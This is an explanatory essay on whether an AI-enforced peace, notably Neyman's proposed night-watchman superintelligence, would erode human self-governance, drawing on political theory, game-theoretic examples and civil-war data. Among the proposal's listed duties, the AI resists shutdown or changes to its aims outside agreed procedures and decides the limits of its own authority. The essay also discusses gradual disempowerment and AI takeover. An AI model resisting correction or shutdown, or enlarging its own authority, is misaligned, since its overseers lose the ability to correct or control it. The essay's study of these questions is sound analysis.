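# Would AI-Enforced Peace Weaken Human Institutions and Self-Governance?

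## What an AI guarantor of peace would do

World government is an old idea that nobody has put into practice. The United Nations comes closest, but it mostly advises national governments. In recent years, some people who work on AI safety have suggested that an AI system far more capable than any person or state could fill the role. It would stop invasions and mass-casualty attacks and leave the rest of politics to people. This raises the questions of whether anyone could build such a system safely and how it would affect the people living under it. Governments today maintain armies, ministries and treaties to deter their neighbours and negotiate their way out of crises. If a machine took over the dangerous part of that work, people might lose the ability to settle conflicts and govern themselves, or they might get better at both with the threat of war gone.

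The question comes up now because countries are competing to build advanced AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish artificial general intelligence, which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, from artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would be far more capable. They warn that a race between the United States and China to build such AI first could end with a rival ahead, with a war, or with humans losing control of the technology. A government that expects a rival's AI to find its submarines and neutralize its nuclear deterrent may be quick to attack in a crisis, even if the expectation is wrong. But the same technology might also let countries make binding promises that nobody would believe today. That would ease what political scientists call a commitment problem,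 in which a deal would benefit both sides but neither trusts the other to keep it later.

International relations scholars call the present system anarchy because no authority stands above states. Rendall and colleagues note that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace anarchy with hierarchy, and that a superintelligence outside human control "might itself become the hierarch". Proposals for an AI guarantor would deliberately put a machine in that position, with a short list of duties.

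Speed is part of the appeal of an AI guarantor. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think it more likely than not that, if nobody agrees to slow down, AI will compress a century of technological progress into a decade once it matches human researchers. They estimate this would require research effort to rise roughly 600-fold over that decade. Their conservative scenario yields a ten-million-fold rise, which leaves a wide margin for delays from drug trials and other experiments that can't be sped up. The superpowers took decades to develop procedures for managing the risk of nuclear war, and diplomats might not have that long this time.

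Other people draw the opposite conclusion from the same fear. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants states to ban the technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would have states do the policing, with narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort against a government that insists on building superintelligence. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the draft, an executive council, at first just the United States and China, would approve inspections by unanimous consensus. Under either plan, people would still do the enforcing and would get plenty of practice at it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a middle option, in which controls attached to AI hardware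 would help states give each other credible assurances, including some to preserve the balance of power and others to protect the sovereignty of states that fall behind. The paper calls both kinds "relatively radical, speculative ideas".

### Losing the ability to govern and losing the authority

A guarantor of peace is an outside power that prevents or punishes violence between the parties to a conflict. So far, all guarantors have been human organisations, such as states, alliances and United Nations missions. In an AI-enforced peace, an AI system would fill that role.

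Institutional capacity is what courts, parliaments, police, armies and informal bodies such as councils of elders can do without outside help. By this definition, a court that works only with foreign judges may hand down excellent rulings and still have little capacity of its own.

Atrophy is the loss of an ability through disuse, where the ability does not come back as soon as people need it again. Free-riding is a choice to contribute less because someone else provides the good. A government that cuts its army because an ally will defend it is free-riding if it could rebuild the army once the ally left. If nobody remains who knows how to run an army, the ability has atrophied. An observer may see the same small army in both cases until the ally leaves, which is why allies' departures are such valuable evidence.

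Self-governance means that people make, enforce and change the rules they live under. It requires both ability and authority, which arguments about AI guarantors often conflate. People lose the ability to govern when their institutions can no longer do the work, for example because nobody in the finance ministry can draft a budget or nobody in the foreign ministry has negotiated a ceasefire. They lose the authority when someone else has the final say, even if their own institutions remain competent. A capable parliament, for instance, lacks full authority if a foreign official can strike down its laws. A newly independent country with only three trained judges has the authority to run its own courts but too few people to do it.

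A decree can remove or restore authority overnight, but the ability to govern declines over years and takes years to rebuild. Evidence about one therefore settles little about the other. If courts improved under foreign supervision, that would be a good answer to someone who feared they would decay, but not to someone who objects to the supervision itself. The two losses may still be connected, since people learn to govern largely by making decisions and might lose the skill after a long period without authority.

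### The singleton

A world order with one power at the top is usually called a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify.

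A singleton need not run everything. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence acting as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as basic security, that people would otherwise hardly notice in daily life. A singleton could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that rival powers cannot, but a bad one would have no competitors to correct it. When a state today adopts a ruinous system, other states may overtake it or intervene, its people may emigrate, and its neighbours' success may inspire a revolt. Bostrom observed that a bad singleton would face none of these pressures. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* disputes the premise, arguing that any power without outside rivals would split into factions.

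### The night-watchman proposal

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* is the most concrete version of a limited AI guarantor. Eric Neyman, who works at the Alignment Research Center, an organisation that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, posted it on the online forum LessWrong after a week visiting Forethought, the research group that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper. Forethought does not endorse the proposal. After writing the post, Neyman learned that the researchers Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking along very similar lines in 2022 and had used almost the same name for the idea.

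The name comes from the night-watchman state, a concept in political theory that Robert Nozick popularised. This is the smallest possible government, which protects people from violence and theft and keeps a monopoly on force so that it can continue to do so. Neyman applies the idea to countries instead of citizens. At the level of individuals, the AI would do even less than Nozick's state. It would not need to handle one-off murders, ordinary crime or small disputes, which would remain the job of national governments.

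In Neyman's scenario, several powers are racing to build ASI and tension between them is rising. Within a year or two, the world goes from humans making most important decisions without much AI help to full superintelligence. Researchers have basically solved alignment, so people trust the systems they train. The night watchman might then be the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China, which would agree on a written list of its duties and inspect its training closely enough to rule out hidden loyalties. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that the two governments' worries about uncontrollable systems are converging, though it adds that "shared anxiety is not a policy".

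Solved alignment is a very large assumption, as several readers told Neyman in the comments. But it is useful for studying decay, because it sets aside the possibility that the guarantor turns on people and leaves the harder question of how a well-behaved guarantor would affect them.

The duties are these:

- It prevents large-scale aggression and catastrophe: invasions, genocide, the release of an engineered virus. To do this it watches the world, as unobtrusively as it can.
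- It prevents the creation of rival superintelligences, either by stopping the training runs that might produce them or by auditing the results. It also keeps improving itself, so that the level of AI it considers safe for others can rise over time.
- It resists attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures that the founding powers agreed in advance.
- It blocks early lock-in, meaning decisions made during the transition that later generations could not undo. Neyman's examples are a country claiming a large part of outer space before anyone understands what it is worth, and a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent.
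- It prevents extortion and other underhanded tactics in negotiations between countries.

Neyman illustrates the first duty with Russia preparing to invade Poland. The night watchman notices and warns Russia that the attack will fail, because the watchman is far more powerful. A rational Russian government backs off, so the threat is ordinarily enough to keep the peace. If Russia does not back off, the watchman destroys the weapons without injuring anyone.

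The guarantor in this example stops Russia and Poland from going to war over their dispute but leaves the two governments to settle it. They might negotiate, which would keep their diplomats in practice, or they might leave the dispute unresolved for fifty years because waiting has become safe. (One commenter noted that banning war also changes what each side can fall back on when talks fail.) Much of the disagreement about atrophy is over whether governments would negotiate or wait.

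Under the proposal, states would immediately lose the final say over going to war, building the most powerful AI, and claims in space. They would keep their authority over taxes, schools, courts and most domestic law. Parliaments would have as much work as before, but military planners would have less. The abilities most likely to weaken from disuse are therefore few, mainly defence, deterrence and managing military crises.

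The guarantee might also exclude some territories. Neyman accepts that China may refuse to join without an explicit exception for Taiwan, and compares such bargains to the compromises over slavery and representation in the United States Constitution. People in an excepted territory would still face the dangers that the guarantee removes elsewhere, and would still need the skills to deal with them. The post also outlines rules for amendment and several variants, including separate American and Chinese watchmen.

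### Narrow and broad guarantors

The night watchman is a narrow guarantor that stops large-scale violence and does little else. A broad guarantor would also mediate the disputes behind the violence, judge who is in the right, and perhaps administer territory or run public services. The same machine could do either job, since a superintelligence able to disarm Russia without casualties could presumably also draft a fair border treaty, and might well do it better than the foreign ministries of the two countries involved.

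A narrow guarantor and a broad one could affect human institutions very differently, so a conclusion about one may not hold for the other. Under a narrow guarantor, people would still have to do most of the work of government. Under a broad one, a minister could always pass a difficult case to the AI, and disuse could spread from armies to courts and legislatures.

The line between them is not always clear, and some of the duties Neyman describes fall close to it. Preventing genocide means acting inside a state's borders, and preventing a permanent dictatorship means judging which governments count as one. To prevent underhanded negotiation, someone has to decide where hard bargaining ends and extortion begins. One commenter asked what the watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to make arrests, and whether that would count as an invasion.

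Neyman suggests leaving such questions to a court-like body of humans, AIs or humans with AI assistance, or else instructing the guarantor to simulate a panel of people and adopt whatever the panel would have agreed. The choice matters more than its place among the "interpretive details" implies. With a human court, people would keep debating and deciding the limits of the peace, whereas a guarantor that simulated a panel would decide the limits of its own authority. That would give even a narrow design one of the main features of a broad one.

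### Evidence by analogy

No AI guarantor of peace, narrow or broad, exists, so all the evidence about its effects on institutions comes by analogy from cases in which human outsiders kept the peace.

Foreign administrations most closely resemble a broad guarantor. Starting in 1999, for instance, United Nations officials held the powers of a government in Kosovo and East Timor. These cases can show what happens to local institutions when outsiders have the final say, and whether people learn to govern from administrators who overrule them.

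Long peacekeeping missions come closer to the night watchman. The troops keep the sides apart, as United Nations forces have done in Cyprus since the 1960s, while local leaders remain responsible for settling the conflict. These missions offer evidence on whether leaders keep bargaining when failure no longer leads to fighting. On a smaller scale, researchers have studied communities where outside courts or police arrived when people already had their own ways of handling disputes. These studies help show whether outside enforcement displaces those practices or supports them.

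Military alliances can show how protection from attack, by itself, affects defence budgets and perhaps the wider state, because an ally that promises to repel invaders usually leaves domestic government alone.

In all of these cases, it is hard to tell whether outsiders weakened local institutions, because they tend to go where institutions are already weak or a war has just ended. A weak court in a country with peacekeepers may have been weak before they came. The better studies try to compare places that were similar to begin with. Departures also provide evidence of local capacity, because when a protector leaves, as the United States left Afghanistan in 2021, local institutions have to work without outside help or fail in public view.

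## The case that enforced peace makes human institutions decay

The fear that protection makes people helpless is much older than AI. Its best-known proponents wrote in the nineteenth century about kings and central governments. They granted that the ruler was competent and well-meaning, much as Neyman does for the night watchman, but argued that people would still come to harm because they would forget how to run their own affairs.

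In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill challenged the common saying that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. For the sake of argument, he supposed that such a ruler existed, with good laws, fair courts, light taxes and honest officials. He acknowledged that this was a large concession, because the despot would need accurate information about every branch of government in every district and enough hours in the day to supervise it all. No king could do that, but a superintelligence perhaps could, so Mill's thought experiment fits an AI guarantor with broad duties better than it fitted any monarch he knew of.

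Mill objected to what despotism would do to its subjects. He argued that few people think hard about public questions when their conclusions can have no effect, and hardly anyone trains for an office they have no chance of holding. Some ability would survive, because families would still manage their own business, scholars would still study nature, and the despot's officials would learn some rules of administration. But people outside the government would understand politics about as well as someone who has never held a tool understands carpentry. They would also stop caring about their country, because they would have nothing to do for it. Eventually they would accept bad government as one of the "visitations of Nature".

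Mill called a good despotism more harmful than a bad one in an advanced society because it makes people more passive. He thought nearly two generations of mild rule under Augustus had left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius. He expected a nation in this state to decline within a few generations, and often to be conquered by a stronger despot or a hardier neighbour. An AI guarantor would prevent the conquest, the worst outcome Mill foresaw, but it would also remove the event most likely to show people how far they had declined.

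Two decades earlier, the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America*, had described a gentler kind of rule that he thought democracies might slide into. He had no name for it, because "despotism" and "tyranny" suggested cruelty. An "immense and tutelary power" would act as people's guardian, keeping them safe, foreseeing their needs, directing their industry and managing their main concerns. It would resemble a parent, except that it would keep people in childhood for ever instead of preparing them for adulthood. It would seldom force anyone to act, but it would cover society with small, uniform rules, and people would use their own judgment a little less each day until they lost the habit.

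Tocqueville did not think elections would cure this dependence. He expected voters to throw it off only long enough to choose a master, and he thought people who had given up governing themselves in small matters would choose badly in large ones. The same objection can be made to the claim that an AI guarantor would be harmless because states had agreed to it by treaty and could amend its duties. The power to amend those duties would be of little use if governments had lost the judgment to exercise it.

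### Taylor's argument about the state

Mill and Tocqueville wrote about rulers who manage nearly everything. In the introduction to *The Possibility of Cooperation*, the political theorist Michael Taylor (1987) challenged the case for even a minimal state, the claim that people need one to keep the peace. That claim goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who argued that everyone prefers peace to a war of all against all, but nobody has a reason to hold back while others might attack. Everyone should therefore agree to set up a government strong enough to restrain them all. Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does best by breaking the rules whatever the others do, but if everyone does so, they all end up worse off than if they had kept them.

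Taylor spends much of the book showing that people can sometimes escape the dilemma unaided. If they expect to deal with each other repeatedly and care enough about the future, it can be in each person's interest to cooperate for as long as the others do. Such cooperation is fragile, especially in large groups, and Hobbes's defenders want a state for that reason.

In his last chapter, Taylor argues that people who have long lived with police, courts and officials come to rely on them, even for quarrels that concern only a few neighbours. They pay their taxes and feel they have done their duty to others. They also see less voluntary help, so they have less reason to expect it or offer it. Taylor compares the state to an addictive drug, because each dose increases the need for the next. Hobbes may therefore have described people as they would be just after losing a government they had long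 depended on, and mistaken this for how people would be if they had never had one.

This is a problem for anyone who justifies a guarantor by pointing to how badly people get along without one. If the guarantor makes them worse at getting along, the justification grows stronger every year even though the guarantor is doing damage. A review after thirty years of AI-enforced peace might well conclude, perhaps correctly, that governments couldn't manage without it, but that would not show they had needed it at the start.

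Taylor also points out that states can move the dilemma from within societies to between them. A society that builds a state to protect its members alarms its neighbours, who build states and armies of their own. An AI guarantor would end this sequence because no outside rival would be left to alarm. The dependence he describes would then extend to everyone, leaving no population outside it for comparison.

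Taylor acknowledged that he could prove little of this. He cited Richard Titmuss's study of blood donation, which found that supply kept pace with demand in England and Wales, where nearly all donors were unpaid volunteers. The United States and Japan, which relied heavily on payment, had shortages. Taylor thought the comparison was consistent with his view that altruism encourages more altruism, but did not confirm it. The three countries also differed in many other ways, and the study was about payment rather than policing.

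### How the decay would come about

These writers run together several processes that could happen separately, and that would leave different kinds of damage behind.

The simplest mechanism of decay is disuse. People lose skills they no longer use, and institutions lose those skills when the people who have them retire. A foreign ministry whose last ceasefire negotiator left twenty years ago may have excellent files but nobody who can tell whether the other side is bluffing. Taylor quotes the sociologist Richard Sennett, who thought that city dwellers had handed over so much of their conflict to the police that they could imagine a quarrel only as the start of violence. Sennett wanted neighbourhoods to take back responsibility for making peace because he believed that people learn to handle conflict through practice.

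People may also stop investing in abilities that they have not yet lost. Mill's subjects who see no point in training for office are one example, and a government that closes its staff college because the guarantor has made wars impossible is another. A government can also lose interest in its own people. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI use, compares a future state that lives off AI revenue to states that live off oil, because a government that doesn't need its citizens' work has less reason to look after them. The paper overstates the comparison when it describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is untrue of the last two. But a government that needs neither taxpayers nor soldiers has two fewer reasons to keep its people educated and content, and a guarantor of peace would remove the need for soldiers.

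Bargaining raises a different problem, moral hazard, in which governments compromise less because someone else bears the consequences of failure. Suppose two countries dispute the water of a river. A settlement would cost each of them $4 billion in concessions. Without one, there is a 10% chance of a war that would cost each of them $100 billion, so refusing to settle has an expected cost of $10 billion and both governments should make a deal. If a guarantor rules out war, refusing costs each country only the trade lost while the dispute continues, say $1 billion. Both governments now do better by waiting. They may be as skilled at negotiating as before but have less reason to do it.

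Mill described something similar in India, though in how rulers treated their subjects rather than how they bargained with each other. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), he wrote that the British had disarmed the Indian states and promised in return to defend each prince against enemies abroad and rebels at home. He argued that fear of revolt and conquest had been the main check on these rulers, and that once they were safe from both, they either plundered their people or became too feeble to protect them from armed gangs.

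The same history shows how blame shifts to the guarantor. Once Britain had the power to stop a prince's abuses, Mill held it responsible for every abuse it allowed. A treaty obliged the rulers of Oudh, in northern India, to reform their administration and follow British advice. For more than fifty years they did neither, while Britain complained and occasionally threatened. Britain then took over the government, and Mill defended the takeover as long overdue. The British had first promised only defence and ended up governing, partly because everyone knew they could. An AI guarantor with a short list of duties would face similar pressure whenever a government mistreated its people and the AI did not intervene. Voters who credit the AI for peace and blame it for everything else also have less reason to reward or punish their own ministers.

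The last process affects who becomes a leader. When a protector decides who prospers, ambitious people learn to win its favour. In *The East India Question* (1853), Karl Marx described most of the Indian princes as recent usurpers enthroned through English intrigue. He also reported that British authorities valued hereditary princes as servile tools who held back bolder men. An incorruptible AI wouldn't take flattery or bribes, but if states could appeal to it, or to a court that interpreted its duties, governments would still promote the officials who were best at presenting a case, perhaps over those who could strike a deal with neighbouring states.

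These processes differ in how long they would outlast the guarantor. A government that refuses to compromise because war is impossible has a strong reason to change its mind once war becomes possible. Blame would also return quickly to whoever was left in charge. Skills lost through disuse, and a generation of leaders picked for the wrong talents, would take longer to replace, so the argument for lasting damage depends on how long replacing them would take.

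### A small model of lasting loss

A toy calculation with made-up numbers helps distinguish a temporary decline from a permanent one, but it is not evidence about any real country.

Let C be a society's capacity to settle disputes, from 0 (none) to 1 (as good as it could be). Let u be the share of disputes that people settle themselves, with the guarantor handling the rest. Each year capacity falls by 5% through retirement and forgetting, and practice adds 0.20·u·(1 − C). The last factor means that people who have less to learn gain less from practice. Capacity settles where the gain equals the loss:

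0.20·u·(1 − C) = 0.05·C, which gives C = 0.20·u / (0.20·u + 0.05).

If people settle all their disputes themselves (u = 1), C stabilizes at 0.80. If they settle only a fifth of them, it drops to about 0.44. This decline is serious but easily reversible. Once people resume settling all their disputes, a quarter of the remaining gap closes each year, so C rises from 0.44 to about 0.72 in five years.

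In this version, anyone can learn by practising. But some skills may have to be learned from people who already have them. New judges learn from experienced judges, and a government with no skilled negotiators may learn little from a negotiation. We can represent this by multiplying the gain from practice by C, which makes it 0.20·u·C·(1 − C). Capacity then settles at 1 − 0.25/u, or at zero if that figure is negative.

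| Share of disputes people settle themselves (u) | C settles at, if anyone can learn by practising | C settles at, if practice needs existing skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0 |

Capacity collapses when u is below 0.25 for the same reason an epidemic dies out when each patient infects fewer than one other person. When few skilled people remain, each unit of capacity generates 0.20·u units of new capacity a year and loses 0.05 units, so it can replace itself only if u is above 0.25.

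The collapse is slow, so it is easy to miss. With u at 0.2, capacity falls from 0.75 to about 0.52 in ten years and to 0.20 in fifty. Recovery is slow too. If people then take back every dispute, capacity reaches only 0.46 after another ten years. It would reach 0.77 from the same starting point if anyone could learn by practising. From 0.01, it would take about thirty years to get halfway back to 0.75.

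The case for lasting loss therefore depends on the premise that practice requires existing skill. Even then, the model allows an eventual recovery if some skill survives and people start settling most of their own disputes again. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it.

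A long decline could become a trap if people who feel less capable take on fewer disputes themselves, which is Taylor's addiction. Suppose u always equals C and practice still needs existing skill. With these numbers, a society whose C starts above 0.5 drifts down towards 0.5. If a shock then pushes C below 0.5, it falls to zero, even though the guarantor never forbade anyone to settle their own disputes.

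### Versions of the argument about AI

Writers on AI have described the same trap. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and work around it. Each time, people get worse at exercising judgment, which makes it more sensible to leave them out the next time. Eventually nobody has the expertise or the standing to contest the machine's decisions. Much like Tocqueville's citizens, people keep the vote and their formal authority but lose the power that used to go with them.

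The term "gradual disempowerment" comes from a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises this family of scenarios, contrasts it with older stories in which an AI suddenly seizes control. In gradual disempowerment, AI systems overtake human experts in one field after another, and institutions slowly stop serving human interests without any AI having to rebel. Governments and economies respond to people today largely because they depend on people's work and support, and they would respond less as that dependence faded.

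*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use AI systems now, suggests how this decay might begin. Before people compete with autonomous AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are efficient, even though their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want without anyone deciding that it should. The paper also cautions that deferring to an AI is not in itself a problem or a sign of disempowerment, so not all reliance on AI should be treated as decay.

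Gradual disempowerment could happen without a guarantor of peace. It might even happen faster among rival armed states, because each would fear falling behind if it kept humans in charge. This makes it hard to use as evidence against AI-enforced peace. If parliaments weakened in a world where machines did most of the work and also prevented wars, it would be hard to tell whether the automation or the enforced peace was responsible.

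Enfeeblement is a narrower worry about individuals. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe it as people coming to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, and class it among the risks that arise without any single system behaving badly. Researchers have begun to measure lost skills among people who use AI at work. But a country can survive a great deal of enfeeblement if enough people somewhere keep the skill, just as it survives most citizens being unable to grow food.

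Kai Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, asks what "enough" would have to mean. Like Mill, he first sets aside the easy objection, imagining an AI that carries out every assigned task flawlessly but has no right to decide which purposes matter. People could then safely give up many skills, as most of them gave up navigating by the stars. The remaining danger, which Yao calls capacity dissolution, is that the work keeps getting done while the people who rely on it lose the ability to explain, challenge or correct it. This can happen even if specialists keep their skills and people have a formal right of appeal.

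Yao thinks people need to keep the ability to set and revise goals, give reasons for relying on a result, contest it, refuse the system and rebuild the practice without it, and take part in the shared activities through which people learn all this. Under a guarantor of peace, the ability to refuse would be the hardest to keep. A government without an army could make little use of a legal right to leave the arrangement, and the night watchman would in any case resist changes outside the agreed procedures.

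Yao's explanation of why nobody notices the loss also applies well to enforced peace. A good essay used to show that a student understood the subject, but a student can now hand one in without that understanding. Similarly, a quiet border has been some evidence that two governments could manage their relations, but a guarantor would keep it quiet whether or not they could. Yao presents his argument as conceptual and does not claim to have measured any loss.

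### Where the case is weakest

Mill and Tocqueville were describing power that reaches into everything, and both made exceptions that a narrow guarantor of peace might fit. Mill allowed that a despot who rarely used his power, and let people act as if they governed themselves, would avoid a considerable part of the harm, because political activity and the capacity for public affairs could then grow. He thought the arrangement unstable, since public opinion would eventually turn against the ruler, who would have to give way or crush it. But that conflict arises because the ruler keeps supreme control of laws and taxes. A guarantor that never touched either would give people fewer occasions to defy it.

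Tocqueville feared control over the small details of life, because people feel it every day and gradually stop using their own will. He thought that obedience required only on rare, important occasions falls on few people and does less to their character. He was even tempted to say that people needed freedom more in small matters than in large ones, if they could be sure of keeping one kind without the other. He noted that the Roman emperors had unchecked power, yet most provinces had their own administrations and the empire was full of active municipalities. An AI that stopped invasions and otherwise stayed out of sight would be much more like those emperors than like the guardian he dreaded. Wilhelm von Humboldt, whom Taylor quotes on how reliance on the state weakens mutual help, wanted the state to provide only security.

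In the model, u would fall near zero for defence and military crises under a night watchman, but stay close to 1 for everything else. Losing defence and military crisis skills would matter mainly if the guarantor failed or left.

Moral hazard is the part of the case that holds up best if the guarantor's role is narrow. Even a guarantor that only prevents war removes the danger that pushes governments to compromise. If they stopped negotiating as a result, they would get out of practice at peaceful diplomacy too. Whether they would stop depends on how leaders behave, which neither Mill's princes nor any thought experiment can settle.

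The Indian evidence is weak for other reasons too. Mill had spent most of his working life at the East India Company's head office, and his account of the princes' decline served to defend a British annexation. He also believed that some peoples were too "barbarous" to govern themselves, which made him quick to blame the character of Indian rulers. Marx agreed that the protected states were in "permanent decay", but he attributed this partly to their finances. They paid tribute to the British, in cash or in troops under British officers, and had to support two governments on one revenue. They had also given up the right to conduct diplomacy or to settle disputes among themselves without the Governor-General. Neither account separates the harm done by protection from the harm done by tribute and British control, so a guarantor that took no tribute, appointed no rulers and left diplomacy alone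 might have had quite different effects.

It is also unclear how many political skills depend on a core of people who already have them. A finance ministry can use manuals and foreign advisers to learn how to draft a budget, but reading an adversary's intentions in a crisis may be harder to learn that way. Countries with little experience of courts or parliaments have built both, which suggests that capacity rarely starts from zero. A society that kept written records and a few teachers would have more to start from than it does in the model.

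Mill himself accepted some outside guarantees. He believed that people learn to value free institutions by fighting for them, and that liberty given to them by others has "nothing real, nothing permanent". But in the same essay, *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*, he argued that using force to stop one state from intervening in another is always rightful, if not always prudent. His example was Hungary, whose revolt against Austria seemed likely to succeed until Russia sent an army to crush it. He thought England would have acted honourably by warning Russia off, because the Hungarians could then have won or lost by their own efforts. Neyman wants the night watchman to do something similar for Poland. If the night watchman also stopped civil wars, though, it would go further than Mill wanted, since the struggles in which he expected people to learn self-government were often armed.

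## The case that enforced peace gives human institutions room to grow

Thomas Hobbes, whose defence of the state Taylor set out to rebut, thought people can build almost nothing until they are safe. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), he imagined a place where people had only their own strength to protect them. There would be "no place for industry, because the fruit thereof is uncertain". Nobody would farm, trade by sea or put up large buildings, and there would be no law, because law needs a common power behind it. Hobbes's definition of war included any period in which people expected fighting, so a guarantor of peace would have to end the fear of attack as well as the attacks.

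Mill worried that protected people would become passive. On Hobbes's account, unprotected people are active, but they spend their effort guarding what they have and can take up politics only when someone else protects them.

Hobbes thought individuals needed a common ruler to keep the peace, but he did not think states did. He compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, but added that their subjects could still work behind the frontier and so avoided the misery of people living without a government. This makes him awkward to cite in support of an AI night watchman, which would mainly keep the peace between countries that already have governments. A defender of AI-enforced peace can reply that frontiers no longer protect anyone from a hydrogen bomb or an engineered virus. They may also offer no protection in a civil war, because the fighting takes place inside them.

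### Why enemies can't simply agree

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would nearly always prefer some division of the stakes to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why sensible leaders sometimes fail to agree on one. Part of his answer is that governments can't credibly reveal what they know about their own strength. Before the war of 1904, Russia refused to compromise with Japan because its leaders thought Japan would not dare attack. The Japanese army was better than they thought, but they had no reason to believe Japan if it said so, and Japan might have ruined its war plan by explaining it.

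The rest of Fearon's answer is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even between enemies who know everything about each other. He describes two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither could trust the other to keep the agreement. Repeated dealings sustain cooperation in much of Taylor's book, but they don't help here because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

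Armies face the same problem when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war. State A wins 70% of the time if it attacks, but only 40% of the time if it waits for B to attack. A expects 60 from attacking (70 minus 10), so it will keep the peace only if it gets at least 60. B expects 50 from attacking (60 minus 10), so it will keep the peace only if A gets no more than 50. No division satisfies both, but if someone could enforce a division, they could find one that both would prefer to war.

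Fearon doubted that many wars start this way. He noted that even in July 1914, European leaders did not think someone was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thought fear of decline was a more common cause. A state that expects a rival to overtake it may attack now to avoid the bargain it would have to accept later, since the rival can't credibly promise to be generous once it is stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to AI and argues that commitment problems in particular add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

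### A worked example

Two armed groups are fighting over resources worth 100. They could split them evenly. If they fight on, each will end up with 35 and the war will consume the rest. A peace deal requires both to disarm, but if only one does, the other can take 90 and leave it with 10. Each group therefore faces these outcomes:

| | The other group disarms | The other group stays armed |
|---|---|---|
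| **It disarms** | 50 | 10 |
| **It stays armed** | 90 | 35 |

Staying armed gives each group a better result in both columns, so both groups stay armed and get 35. This can happen even if they sincerely want peace and have agreed on every clause of the treaty.

Now suppose a guarantor imposes a penalty of 50 on any group that attacks a disarmed rival. Breaking the deal then yields 40, which is less than the 50 from keeping it. Any penalty above 40 would deter an attack if the guarantor always acted, but if it acted only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 80.

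Punishment alone may not be enough, because a group that disarms while the other stays armed still ends up with 10. With the penalty at 50, each group will disarm only if it is at least 71% confident that the other will too. If the guarantor also protects disarmed groups so that they keep at least 40, disarming becomes the better choice whatever the other group does.

The guarantor has made a bargain possible without choosing its terms. Any split that gives each group more than 35 is better for both than war, so they still have to agree on one between 35–65 and 65–35. They also have to decide who will command the police and appoint the judges. These questions weren't worth discussing while neither side could trust the other to disarm.

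The guarantor in this example enforces a deal if there is one and otherwise lets the war continue. The night watchman would forbid war between states with or without a deal, which could leave enemies with less reason to settle, as in the river dispute. But the night watchman would also stop wars like the one between Russia and Japan, where there was no agreement to guarantee.

### What guarantees did for civil wars

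Between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 20% of civil wars. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) attributes the difference to disarmament. Two states can make peace and keep their armies behind their own borders, but rebels and governments have to merge their forces into one, and the side that hands over its weapons first may not survive.

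Walter tested this on 41 civil wars, counting a settlement as successful if it ended the war for at least five years. All six wars with an outside guarantee ended in a successful settlement, compared with two of the 35 without one. Those two were Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, where the rival parties had no disciplined armies of their own to launch a surprise attack. Ethnic wars were no harder to settle than others, and mediation made little difference.

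Guarantees might appear to work only because outsiders offer them when peace is already close. Walter therefore looked separately at the 17 wars in which the two sides had negotiated seriously. All six with a guarantee reached a settlement, compared with two of the other 11. She also found deals that collapsed for lack of a guarantor. In Uganda in 1985, the two sides agreed to share power and create a joint army, but Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force and nobody carried out the terms. Chad's rival factions formed a government of national unity in 1979, but the promised African force did not arrive on schedule and the war resumed within months.

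Six cases are not many, and the way Walter classified them favours her theory. She counted a very large foreign army as a guarantee if it brought peace, so it is hard for such an army to count as a failed guarantee. One of her six successes is Lebanon in 1976, where Syria sent 30,000 troops, but historians usually date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990. *How Civil Wars End* instead credits changing international norms for the negotiated settlements that became usual in the 1990s, and such norms might have encouraged both guarantees and settlements. The perfect record of guarantees in Walter's data probably overstates what a guarantor can do, though Uganda and Chad are good evidence that enemies can agree on terms and still fail to make peace for lack of protection.

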